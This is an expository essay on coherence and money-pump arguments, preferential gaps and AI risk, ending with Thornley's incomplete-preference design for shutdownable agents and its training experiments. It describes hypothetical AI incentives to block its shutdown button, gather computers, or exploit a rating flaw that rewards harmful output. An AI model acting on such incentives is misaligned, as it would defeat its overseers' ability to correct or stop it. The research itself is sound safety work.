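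Thornley also argued that completing a short-sighted agent's preferences need not make it less likely to follow a dominated strategy. For example, the agent might face one of two games with equal probability, each starting with a choice between A and B. In one game, taking B brings a chance to swap it for A+, an improved A. In the other, taking A brings a chance to swap it for B+, an improved B. If the agent takes A with probability p, it makes the dominated choice with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). This equals one half for any p, so committing to A or to B doesn't change the probability of a dominated choice.

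This calculation is correct, but it leaves out the second choice. Suppose that the agent picks at random both times before its preferences are completed. It ends up with A or B three-quarters of the time and with A+ or B+ only a quarter of the time. If its preferences are then completed so that it is indifferent between A and B, indifferent between A+ and B+, and prefers either improved option to either plain one, it will accept every improvement it is offered and end up with A+ or B+ half the time. Probability shifts only from A to A+ and from B to B+, as Wentworth and Lorell promised. Thornley's example shows that completion doesn't always reduce one measure of failure, but it doesn't show that completion is no help.

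### Offers the agent can't foresee

Wentworth replied that the issue was knowing which trades are coming, rather than looking ahead as such. The Caprice Rule requires the agent to have this knowledge, but John and David don't know whether anyone will offer pepperoni after they have accepted anchovy. He thought such rules mostly exploit the ways small decision trees are a poor model of realistic environments.

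Thornley answered that the agent can rely on probabilities. Suppose it holds mushroom, and if it swaps for anchovy, it has a 50 per cent chance of being offered pepperoni. It can predict how likely it would be to accept that offer, treat the swap as a lottery between anchovy and pepperoni, and compare the lottery with mushroom. If it prefers the lottery, it makes the swap. If it has no preference, neither choice is dominated.

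The second case is possible even though pepperoni beats mushroom. Thornley described someone who cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. Love may get a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, or the reverse. Job A offers 10 units of money and no love, A+ offers 11 units of money and no love, and B offers 10 units of love and no money. A lottery with a 10 per cent chance of A+ and a 90 per cent chance of B averages 9 units of love and 1.1 of money. (Thornley's comment has 0.11, a slip that doesn't affect the outcome.) The lottery scores 5.84 against job A's 4 with the heavier weight on love, but 4.26 against job A's 6 with the heavier weight on money, so the person has no preference between the lottery and job A.

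Another commenter thought that taking A must still be a mistake. If the better offer turns up, you have A when you could have had A+, and if it doesn't, you have something you can't compare with what you might have had. So going for the lottery never turns out worse and sometimes turns out better. Thornley called this relation statewise pseudodominance and showed that an agent which always obeyed it would have circular preferences:

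- B beats a gamble between B− and A+. If the gamble yields B−, the agent would rather have B, and if it yields A+, the agent has no preference.
- That gamble beats A, by the same reasoning.
- A beats a gamble between A− and B+.
- That gamble beats B.

This is a strong reply, because the commenter's principle would give the agent the very defect that the money-pump arguments are best at punishing.

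The commenter then designed a pump in which the agent pays a small fee at the start to complete its own preferences. After several corrections he withdrew it, because he realized he had misread the rule, which would not lead the agent into the loss that the fee was supposed to prevent. He now thought the rule made self-modification pointless, though he was only about 80 per cent sure of his new understanding.

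The pizza figures support him. An agent with David's and John's utility functions that knows how likely each offer is can compare whole plans before the first offer arrives. Vetoing trade by trade is worth 3.02 on each function and the randomized plan is worth 3.07, so the agent rejects the veto plan without a contract or any change to its preferences. More generally, Petersen's results imply that no commitment can predictably benefit an agent that follows his rule. The bargaining argument works against committees that vote on one trade at a time, but it has much less force against an agent that chooses among plans, unless the agent has no usable probabilities for what it will face.

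Wentworth also noticed that in all of Thornley's examples, the agent was indifferent between keeping its gaps and closing them. Thornley conceded this. An agent that prefers X to Y will usually resist having that preference reversed, because the reversal would lead it to make choices it now considers bad. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference for X, since choosing X was already acceptable to it. Thornley called this a serious limitation for his own plans. The philosopher Tim L. Williamson has argued that agents with gaps will often want to keep them, because closing one changes their choices between other options for the worse. Thornley had not been convinced by the short version of that argument.

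### When a deal might fail

Wentworth and Lorell listed several problems with their own argument. Subagents who disagree about which offers are likely may find no contract that appeals to both, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement. A pizza they don't like may also be worth holding because they can trade it. If many vegetarian neighbours will swap sausage for mushroom, John and David should sometimes give up a pizza they prefer for mushroom, which will become less valuable to them as the time left to trade runs out. A contract would then have to specify a policy for responding to new information instead of a list of preferences.

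The argument is harder to make when nobody will ever offer a particular trade. If no one will exchange pepperoni for anchovy, David's concession is worthless and the contract shifts no probability, so the system is indifferent to completing its preferences. One commenter pointed out that many important choices have this feature because people can't undo them. He imagined John and David dying on a desert island, with a chance that a boat will come and take only one of them. Neither will agree to a contract under which only the other is rescued, and the commenter expected them to fight. Wentworth granted that the argument might not hold when irreversible choices rule out some trades, though he thought a weaker form of it would. The island case may still fit his argument, since John and David could agree to toss a coin for the seat if both feared a fight.

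Reaching the bargain can also take more resources than it yields. A commenter cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics, according to which a buyer and a seller who each keep their valuation private can't, in general, be sure of trading whenever a trade would benefit both, unless someone subsidizes them. This obstacle may be smaller inside a machine than in a market, because one part of the machine could perhaps inspect another's utility function directly.

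"Why Not Subagents?" uses the market version of its argument to challenge economists. If most real markets have no joint utility function, then everyone in them could gain from the right contracts, and whoever arranged those contracts could charge a share. "Why ain't you rich yet?" the post asks. Perhaps, as it suggests, nobody has tried hard enough. But if such contracts stay rare after people have tried to sell them, that will be evidence that striking the bargain costs more than the theory assumes.

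### Selection in place of bargaining

*Crystal Healing — or the Origins of Expected Utility Maximizers* appeared on LessWrong in the same month. It is also about how maximizers might develop from things with incomplete preferences, but focuses on the processes that select agents. A defender therefore no longer has to show that the agent would notice a loss, prefer a contract or manage to sign one, as long as whatever shapes the agent favours the version that does better.

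Wentworth and Lorell had already acknowledged an inconsistency in their model: an agent that judges every trade as though it were the last would be unlikely to sign a contract for the sake of later trades. They suggested that the planning could come from a designer, evolution, or stochastic gradient descent (the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections). A training process that scores everything with one reward also supplies a common scale for all the situations it covers, which separate bargains lacked.

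Another commenter, Max H, thought that very little selection would be needed. In his view, an agent with any number of preference gaps lacks only a simple tie-breaking function, and he doubted that the choice of function would much affect the agent's behavior. This is plausible if improving one option by a dollar or two would close each gap. It is less plausible if the gaps persist however much either option is improved, because two ways of filling them can then lead to opposite choices in almost everything the agent does.

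Selection can also favour foresight instead of completeness. In Thornley's pair of games, if the first has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, a designer who makes the short-sighted agent always choose B cuts the chance of a dominated choice to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer has to let the agent look ahead, which can allow it to avoid the loss while keeping its preferences incomplete. One of Thornley's critics found it odd to imagine a process that trains an agent thoroughly against dominated strategies but leaves it short-sighted.

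## How much of the case for AI risk depends on the claim

The coherence argument matters for AI risk only if expected utility maximizers are likely to be dangerous. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that knowing an AI is a maximizer would not help us judge whether it is dangerous, and the replies to him help show how much Thornley's correction matters.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Shah considered preferences over whole histories, the same move that excused the ice-cream buyer. On this approach, even a robot that lies on the ground and twitches is a perfect maximizer. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. Shah used "goal-directed" in its ordinary sense,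 roughly acting in similar ways across situations to bring something about, and picking up useful resources on the way. His objection would stand even if all of Gustafsson's money pumps worked on machines.

A reviewer of Shah's post later complained that readers had concluded the theorems are always empty. The reviewer gave the counterexample of a bacterium swimming in search of food. Its energy is limited, so if we count energy as the resource, we can ask whether the bacterium wastes any, and either answer would be informative. The reviewer added that the trick with histories works less well once we specify what a system would do in every situation, not just what it did in one. Shah agreed with most of this. He had been attacking an argument that used no fact about an AI except its intelligence. If counterfactual behaviour counted, he might have to change his title to say that coherence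 arguments do not imply AI risk, but he thought the post would be effectively the same.

Another commenter suggested that physics excludes most of the strange maximizers. An agent that responds to each history in an arbitrary way needs something like a table with an entry for every history. If it receives one of two signals at each step, after a hundred steps there are about 10³⁰ possible histories, far too many to store. This limit doesn't exclude harmless behaviour, since a robot that always twitches the same way needs no table.

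### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace answered Shah in a 2021 post for the research group AI Impacts. She thought he had treated a question about probability as a question about logic. Coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others.

She also argued that an agent can look coherent to an observer and still be under pressure to change. In her analogy, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. We expect the quarrelling couple to drive off eventually. Similarly, we would expect an agent with conflicting motives to change, even if a utility function fits its behaviour so far.

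Grace's more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something worse than the original $5 membership. If the assistant likes better memberships and saving money, but weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, its own preferences give it a reason to stop doing so. It may instead have wanted this sequence, in which case it has no such reason. Grace expected pressure toward coherence to reach an AI by three routes: the AI may reform itself, its makers or a selection process may reform it, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it.

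Thornley's policy would also have saved money in the gym example, since the assistant would have remembered turning down the $5 membership. Another of Grace's examples is the kind of case he disputes. A creature has no preference about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. She calls this indifference, but raising the price from twelve to thirteen doesn't change the creature's attitude, so in Thornley's terms it is a preferential gap. She expects the pressure for coherence to make the creature value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones.

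The pressure to settle on an exchange rate is supposed to come from waste. Without a fixed rate, the creature might trade fourteen blue balls for a red one and later trade the red one back for eleven. But if it follows Thornley's policy, it remembers that it gave up fourteen and refuses eleven. It loses nothing, so avoiding waste gives it no reason to settle on a rate.

A maker with firm exchange rates has a reason to train gaps out of an AI assistant's preferences. Suppose the maker values a red ball at exactly twelve blue balls. An assistant with such gaps might trade fourteen blue balls for a red one on the maker's behalf, which would leave the maker two blue balls worse off. Grace describes a similar conflict, in which you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. A maker who is as unsure as the assistant about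 what a red ball is worth has no such reason, and a maker who wants an AI that accepts shutdown may have a reason to train some gaps in.

Grace argues separately that less waste means more goal-directedness. A company that goes through three chief executives with different plans will spend one week expanding into textiles and the next cutting everything outside its main business. It would get further by sticking to any one of the plans. The argument is persuasive for agents that keep reversing themselves. But an agent with gaps in its preferences that chooses a plan and carries it out doesn't reverse itself, so it can pursue that plan as forcefully as a maximizer would.

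Grace acknowledged that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that humans have not become coherent under it in hundreds of thousands of years. They still insist on incoherent answers to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate Independence. She warned against reading too much into this, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans far longer. She also allowed that the argument may not apply to an AI that has nothing much like preferences, although its makers' preferences would probably exert similar pressure.

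### Defending the conclusion without the theorem

Thornley's critics could also give up premise 1 and argue for the conclusion it supports in some other way. Max H thought expected utility maximizers are a simple and natural kind of powerful agent, so people who set out to build powerful agents will probably find them. On this view, one or two preferential gaps hardly matter.

Thornley granted that this might be so, and denied only that there is good reason to expect other kinds of agents to turn into maximizers. His reply removes only a supporting argument for people who fear that ordinary training will produce a maximizer. People who think a safer kind of agent is not worth building, because it would complete its own preferences once it was clever enough, relied much more heavily on the claim that gaps in an agent's preferences leave it worse off. They now need something like the argument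 from bargaining subagents, or evidence about training.

In LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, one reviewer agreed with Habryka that Thornley had attacked a weak version of the argument. In the reviewer's own version, researchers are interested in goal-directed systems from the outset, because we want AI to achieve goals for us, we worry about AI with bad goals, and stopping such an AI is itself a goal. Researchers therefore need the right mathematics for describing these systems. The reviewer counted the theorems as moderate evidence for expected utility, since their assumptions match many of our intuitions about pursuing a goal rationally, and saw stronger evidence in control theory, learning theory and game theory, which use expected utility extensively. In the reviewer's view, anyone who wants to challenge it should show where those theories fail and offer a better alternative.

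This is a good reason to use expected utility as a research tool, but a weaker reason to expect any particular machine to have complete preferences. A control engineer writes down the objective, so already knows the system has one. Theorists also favour a formalism partly because it is easy to calculate with.

The reviewer's own example of a better theory, infra-Bayesianism, causes some trouble for the defence. It describes an agent that is unsure which probabilities to use and judges each policy by the worst case among them. Such an agent can rank all its options, but in general it violates Savage's sure-thing principle, so it isn't an expected utility maximizer in the sense that premise 1 requires. The reviewer's challenge to Thornley is still fair. The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok provides mathematics for agents with gaps in their preferences, but it doesn't yet have a body of applications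 comparable to control theory's.

### Bales's three premises

Bales offers the most systematic account of what is left of the argument. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least roughly as capable as humans across cognitive tasks, and he states the case with three premises:

- Exploitability: for each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, an agent that violates it can be led through trades to a guaranteed loss.
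- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

He rejects all three, but in each case he looks for a weaker claim that might be true.

Exploitability fails because of Continuity. Gustafsson found no true money pump for agents that violate it, only that such an agent would pay a penny to escape ever smaller risks. Bales thinks a sophisticated AI might well behave like this. If it cared about suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, it might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler couldn't easily exploit this by promising an infinite benefit for £100, because the AI would consider whether the swindler was lying and whether another use of the £100 offered a better chance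 of infinite value. Bales leans towards keeping Continuity as a simplifying assumption, or using a mathematical model that doesn't need it. Some of these models also drop Completeness, but a model that allows more kinds of preference predicts less.

Bales disagrees with Thornley about Completeness and suspects that the money pump for it succeeds. He explains the disagreement by saying that he wants to model how AGI will behave, while Thornley asks whether it will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. But Thornley's conclusion is about whether agents can be represented as maximizers, so this doesn't describe his essay well. A more important difference may be that Bales defines preferences by how an agent is disposed to choose, so a fixed habit of choosing counts as a preference. That definition still allows for an agent that might choose either of two options, whether or not a dollar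 is added to one of them. Bales says he can't discuss the issue fully, and that a modified version of his repairs could work even if the money pump for Completeness fails.

The case for Avoidance is that people, market competition and AI itself will all push strongly towards making AGI competent, and being exploitable is a kind of incompetence. Bales begins his reply with the example of a company board. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many companies still use majority voting despite fierce competition, so either these cyclic preferences rarely harm them or majority voting has advantages that make up for the harm. Elections can also make a country's preferences inconsistent, as successive governments reverse each other's priorities.

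Greater intelligence might even make exploitation easier. Bales cites work suggesting that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. An agent that notices more about the world can have more detailed preferences, and a larger set is harder to keep consistent. The researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has defended the same idea about AI. Bales calls these considerations suggestive at most, and the comparison with animals doesn't show what would happen to a machine whose designers were trying to make it consistent.

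His main argument is that making an AGI satisfy the axioms may not be worth the effort. A flaw does no harm if nobody exploits it. To exploit an AGI's circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, someone would have to know about them, want to use them and have some of the mineral. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an AGI against common forms of exploitation, such as fraud, threats or trading by people who know more about the stock market. A developer might do better to teach the AGI finance instead.

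Consistency also takes computation. If a machine describes the world by fifty yes-or-no facts, its probabilities must cover more than a quadrillion possible states. Some researchers conclude that nothing could behave as if it maximized expected utility over a detailed enough description of the world. Bales thinks that goes too far, because a machine could use a coarser description or an approximation.

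He describes a further problem for an AGI that trains its own successor. Suppose the AGI has circular preferences among A, B and C, and makes a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, but the original AGI prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor is paying for something worse. The problem is smaller when the original has a gap between A and C, because the successor's choice then violates none of the original's preferences. Thornley conceded that an agent with a gap has little reason to resist having it filled.

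Bales concludes that competitive pressure will push AGI some way towards behaving like an expected utility maximizer, especially in situations it often meets and where someone is likely to exploit it. Some of those situations will involve humans. So an AGI could look coherent to the people who deal with it while being incoherent in situations where none of them could profit from the incoherence.

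Bales agrees with Shah on Informativeness. We have to restrict the utility functions that an AGI might have in order to predict anything. We might do this by studying current training methods, or by arguing that the AGI's utility function will be fairly simple. Omohundro's chess machine, for example, has a simple function with no limits on when or where it wins its games.

Much of the case for AI risk depends on that restriction, which doesn't require complete preferences. Suppose a machine has two utility functions, one counting its wins at chess and the other its wins at draughts, and can't weigh one game against the other. More computers would help it win more of both, and being switched off would stop it winning either. Collecting computers and staying on therefore score higher on both functions, so the machine prefers them under the unanimity rule, even though its preferences have gaps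 elsewhere. An agent with incomplete preferences is safer in this respect only if the gaps cover choices like these.

Bales raises the related possibility that the exact formalism matters much less than whether AGI will pursue goals and which ones. He only partly accepts this. He would use expected utility alongside game theory, looser ideas about goals, and models from cognitive science, without trusting any of them very far.

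### From preferences to power

In 2024 someone asked on LessWrong what coherence arguments prove about how agents behave. They were baffled by the reception of Thornley's essay, which nobody had refuted in detail, as far as they could find. They were especially interested in what this meant for Yudkowsky's views on shutdown. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky had said that people might understand the problem only by trying to design an agent that lets you press its off switch, and seeing each design fail. He wanted them to do this within an expected utility framework. If the reason for using that framework is that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited, and that isn't true, then the failed designs show only that expected utility maximizers are hard to shut down.

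Yudkowsky had another reason, though. He complained that people respond to the exercise by proposing an agent without explicit utilities, as if the numbers caused the trouble. In his view, the numbers describe whatever makes an agent good at achieving things, so a capable agent will have the same structure whether or not anyone writes down its utility function. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem about dominated strategies, but outsiders can't easily check it. The person asking wanted a public collection of worked problems, each with an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility and an explanation of how to exploit it.

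One reply compared goal-directedness to self-copying in evolution. An agent with a goal wants to stay committed to it and to control more of the world's resources. Evolution can produce such agents, and once the most intelligent agent in the world is one of them, there is no obvious way to reverse this. The questioner answered that this was an intuition, and that anyone who had acquired it from coherence arguments should now reconsider it. That is fair, but the argument doesn't depend on Completeness, because the machine that can't compare chess with draughts would have the same reasons to guard both its goals.

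Wentworth gave the most detailed answer. He thought Thornley's arguments were not quite right in a few ways, but that an important, similar claim was correct. In his view, the classic theorems all start from a list of properties that a powerful agent might not have, rather than from the assumption that the agent is powerful. A better theorem would first need a mathematical definition of "powerful agent". Wentworth's best candidate was an agent that pushes distant parts of the world into a relatively small set of states. He had argued elsewhere that doing this is equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

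It isn't clear that such a theorem would rule out gaps in an agent's preferences. An agent that fills a distant planet with either Fabergé eggs or wedding albums has pushed it into a tiny fraction of its possible states. A utility function could describe this result by giving both outcomes a high score, but that doesn't mean it could also describe how the agent chooses between eggs, albums, and eggs with a dollar attached.

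Wentworth also explained how an undominated policy can be represented as a maximizing one by using a set of weights, much as in Wald's proof. A commenter pointed out that the result holds only if the agent can mix its options, as with the street trader's newspapers.

Wentworth knew of no theorems about agents that are only approximately coherent, which is a serious gap because no real machine will be perfectly coherent. The same commenter supplied a simple theorem of this kind. Suppose mixtures of policies are available, and no other policy would improve an agent's payoff by more than some small amount in every state. Then, for some prior, the agent's expected payoff is within that amount of the highest available. For example, if the street trader tosses her coin nine times in ten and stocks newspapers the other time, she averages 1.9 in either kind of weather, against 2 if she always tossed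 the coin. With equal odds of rain and sunshine, her expected payoff is 0.1 below the best available. So an agent that wastes little must be close to a maximizer if its payoffs are numbers, but the result doesn't cover an agent whose outcomes have no common scale.

Thornley observed in the same discussion that in the year since his essay, nobody had disputed that premise 1 was false. Another participant still found the money pump for Completeness convincing, arguing that in a world full of chance events, an agent has to complete its preferences in advance or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. Thornley replied that chance can also leave an agent with complete preferences worse off than it might have been. Petersen's results for uncertain cases address this objection more fully.

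Wentworth and Lorell returned to the subject in August 2024 with *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which is useful mainly as an answer to the charge that coherence rules out no behavior. The post describes an agent that moves through a series of states, where each state and action fully determine the next state. The agent cares only about its final state. If it values all final states equally, every policy is equally good, so the interesting policies are those that are best when it values some final states more than others.

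Some policies make sense only if every outcome is equally valuable. Suppose a robot with one move left would always go from the kitchen to the hall, or from the hall to the kitchen. The first move makes sense only if the hall is at least as valuable as the kitchen, and the second only if the reverse is true. If those are the only two rooms, the policy fits only if they are equally valuable. Shah's trick doesn't work here because the robot's values can't depend on the route it took.

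Real AI may not be like this. One reader agreed that a maximizer with this restricted sort of utility function is more likely to be frightening, but asked for the argument that "we're sampling from this subset when we make a superintelligence". The reader accused people of switching between the easily defended claim that an AI can be represented as maximizing something and the alarming claim that it maximizes something we recognize. The toy setting also assigns a number to every final state. A robot with a preferential gap between the kitchen and the hall could therefore behave exactly as described, but the analysis would treat it as indifferent between them.

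### Gaps and noise in language models

Language models are a harder case because their choices are partly random. DaemonicSigil, who had suggested that agents with gaps pick a utility function at random, proposed another simple model for language models in the 2024 discussion. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β controls how much utility matters compared with randomness. If there are two possible answers, with utilities of 1 and 0, the agent gives the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when β is 5. DaemonicSigil thought this closely resembled models trained on human ratings, because developers reward them for high ratings and penalize them for straying too far from what they learned in earlier training.

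Such an agent isn't a strict maximizer of U, but that doesn't make it safe. Another commenter warned about cases where extreme scores are rare but still common enough to affect training. Suppose a flaw in the rating system gives a trillion points to a harmful output that the original model produces once in a million tries. If training raises that to once in a thousand, the average score rises by about a billion points, while 99.9 per cent of the model's behaviour can stay much the same. The penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour is small, so training would favour the change.

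Randomness also makes preferential gaps hard to detect. Adding a dollar to the egg is supposed to distinguish a gap from indifference, but the dollar could have a tiny effect on DaemonicSigil's agent even if the agent values the egg and the album equally. If the dollar adds 0.01 to the egg's utility and β is 1, the agent's chance of picking the egg rises from 50 per cent to 50.25 per cent. A tester would need about 160,000 trials for that difference to be twice the standard error. Larger improvements make a better test. If the improvement were worth a whole unit of utility, this agent would pick the egg 73 per cent of the time. A model that still picked the egg only half the time after an improvement it clearly valued would be showing evidence of a gap.

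Tests of transitivity can also wrongly suggest that a model has circular preferences. Suppose a model has gaps between all three of an egg, an album and a vase, and chooses at random between any two of them. Two of the eight possible sets of answers form a circle, so a tester who asks about each pair once will find a circle a quarter of the time, even though the model has no circular preferences. If the model remembers what it has turned down, no trader can use those answers to take its money.

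## Incomplete preferences as a design for AI that accepts shutdown

Thornley had told Habryka that he was working on an example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. In February 2024 he described one in *The Shutdown Problem*, a shorter, updated version of his contest entry. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

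Thornley calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the time until someone presses the shutdown button. His solution is to give the agent preferences between trajectories of the same length but a preferential gap between any two of different lengths. He named this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

For example, a coin-collecting robot that satisfies POST prefers five coins to four when shutdown comes at noon in both cases, or at midnight in both. But it has no preference between any noon result and any midnight result, however many coins we add to either. Most people's gaps in preference are narrower, since enough money would settle the choice between the egg and the album.

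### Why a useful agent usually cares about the button

Suppose the robot prefers two coins before a late shutdown to one coin before a late shutdown. Now consider a third outcome, one coin before an early shutdown. Thornley proves that if the robot's preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between the early outcome and at most one of the late ones:

1. If it is indifferent between the early outcome and the late outcome with one coin, any improvement to the late outcome settles the choice. It therefore prefers two coins and a late shutdown to the early outcome.
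2. If it is indifferent between the early outcome and the late outcome with two coins, any worsening of the late outcome settles the choice. It therefore prefers the early outcome to one coin and a late shutdown.

Adding late outcomes with three or four coins doesn't help, because still only one of them can tie with the early outcome. Where there is no tie, the robot has a reason to stop people from pressing the button if it prefers the late outcome, or to get itself shut down, perhaps by misbehaving, if it prefers the early one.

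Besides Completeness, the proof assumes that the robot is useful enough to prefer some trajectory to another of the same length. It also assumes some instances of Transitivity, which Thornley builds into his definition of indifference, and that the robot's preferences don't change with the other options on offer. Deriving behaviour from preferences requires more assumptions. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley's fuller treatment assumes, among other things, that agents plan by backward induction. Under these assumptions, agents act on their overall preferences between the lotteries their actions lead to. Since many agents could do more for their goals by staying on, many would seem to favour preventing shutdown.

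### Why earlier researchers kept Completeness

In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors looked for a formula for an agent that accepts shutdown and did not find one. One approach they examined was utility indifference, which adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that shutting down always has the same expected utility as carrying on. This creates and maintains the exact tie that the theorem allows. But as Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, the agent then acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

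Posting as EJT, Thornley wrote that the 2015 attempt failed because the researchers "only considered agents with complete preferences", which they thought coherence arguments required. His proposal therefore depends on his 2023 essay. If gaps in an agent's preferences made it follow dominated strategies, a capable agent would have a reason to close them, and a design built on those gaps would fail just when it was needed. If an agent can keep its gaps without loss, researchers can drop Completeness and look again for a design that accepts shutdown.

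Thornley's account of other people's reasons may be incomplete, since Yudkowsky also had a reason for using expected utility that didn't depend on the theorems. But Wentworth, who criticised preferential gaps in other respects, agreed that Completeness is the obstacle. He argued in *What's hard about the shutdown problem* that the behaviour people want from an agent that accepts shutdown implies incomplete revealed preferences.

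*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by other researchers, also uses incomplete preferences, but it treats shutdown as part of a game in which a robot tries to satisfy preferences that a human signals to it. Thornley, by contrast, wants his design to work even if the agent has learned goals that nobody intended.

### From gaps to gambles

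An agent in the real world rarely chooses when it will shut down. It can only change the chances, as in this example from *The Shutdown Problem*, with coins in place of utilities:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if shutdown is early | Coins if shutdown is late | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

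Blocking the button costs the robot a coin but makes a late shutdown much more likely. A robot that maximizes expected coins will block the button.

Thornley proposes that the agent instead compare actions separately for each possible shutdown time. Under this principle, which he calls Timestep Dominance, the agent prefers one action to another if the first gives at least as high an expected utility for every shutdown time and a higher one for some. The robot therefore leaves the button alone, because doing so yields one coin instead of none if shutdown is early and three instead of two if it is late. Thornley's key hypothesis is that resisting shutdown is always dominated by not resisting, because resisting uses time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goals.

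Gaps alone don't produce this behaviour. Suppose we represent the robot by two utility functions, as in the committee model. Both count coins, but one adds 10 points for a late shutdown and the other subtracts 10. The first gives blocking the button a score of 10.8 and leaving it alone 2.2. The second gives blocking −7.2 and leaving 0.2. The functions rank the two actions differently, so the robot has no preference between them and might block the button. Thornley's design needs a further principle, and Petersen found one that, combined with POST, yields a general version of Timestep Dominance. Roughly, the agent sorts outcomes into groups so that it can compare any two outcomes in the same group. It prefers one gamble to another if it likes the first at least as much given each group, and more given at least one group.

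Thornley proved a stronger result in a 2025 paper, which Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. POST and some other conditions imply what they call Neutrality+. When two gambles could end in shutdown at the same set of times, the agent compares them by adding up its expected utility given each time, ignoring how likely each time is. Leaving the button alone scores 1 + 3 = 4, and blocking it scores 0 + 2 = 2.

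Such an agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down, but it doesn't have to believe anything false. This is an advantage over designs that try to convince an agent that shutdown is impossible, because the agent could discover that the belief is false.

### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley again defines preference as reliable choice, so an agent that sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other has no preference between them. To train an agent to satisfy POST, developers therefore have to make it choose randomly between trajectory lengths and then do as well as it can in the time it has.

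Thornley and colleagues tried this with simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In their main example, a run lasts four moves unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An ideal agent presses the button half the time and always collects the best coin for the length it has chosen.

The agent plays the same grid many times, and the experimenters make sure it can't tell the runs apart or remember what it did before. For a coin of value c, the reward is:

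reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, stops long runs from earning more just because they offer more coins.

The power of λ penalizes repeating the same length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first ten runs were all long. The reward for an eleventh long run is multiplied by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while the reward for a short run is multiplied by about 1.69. The agent would alternate between lengths if it could remember earlier runs, but it can't, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability.

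The experiments use two measures:

- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects on average, given the length it chose.
- Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, this is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one, 0.47 if it splits 90 to 10, and 1 if it splits evenly.

Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximizes expected total reward over a series of runs scores as high as possible on both usefulness and neutrality. They then trained agents in nine grids, with 131,072 runs for each agent. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and didn't need many more runs than conventionally trained agents to collect coins effectively. But each agent was trained and tested in a single grid, so the experiment didn't test whether neutrality would carry over to a new one.

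### Tests on new grids and on language models

Cullen and colleagues took up that question with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 grids using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. A revised version from June 2026, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, replaced the Llama-3.2-3B model with two larger ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on kinds of tasks they hadn't been trained on.

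| System | Usefulness: comparison | Usefulness: new reward | Neutrality: comparison | Neutrality: new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent, A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The first three systems are compared with versions trained on a conventional reward, and each of the last two with the same model before fine-tuning. The grid agents trained with the new reward were less useful than the conventional ones on the training grids but more useful on new grids, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

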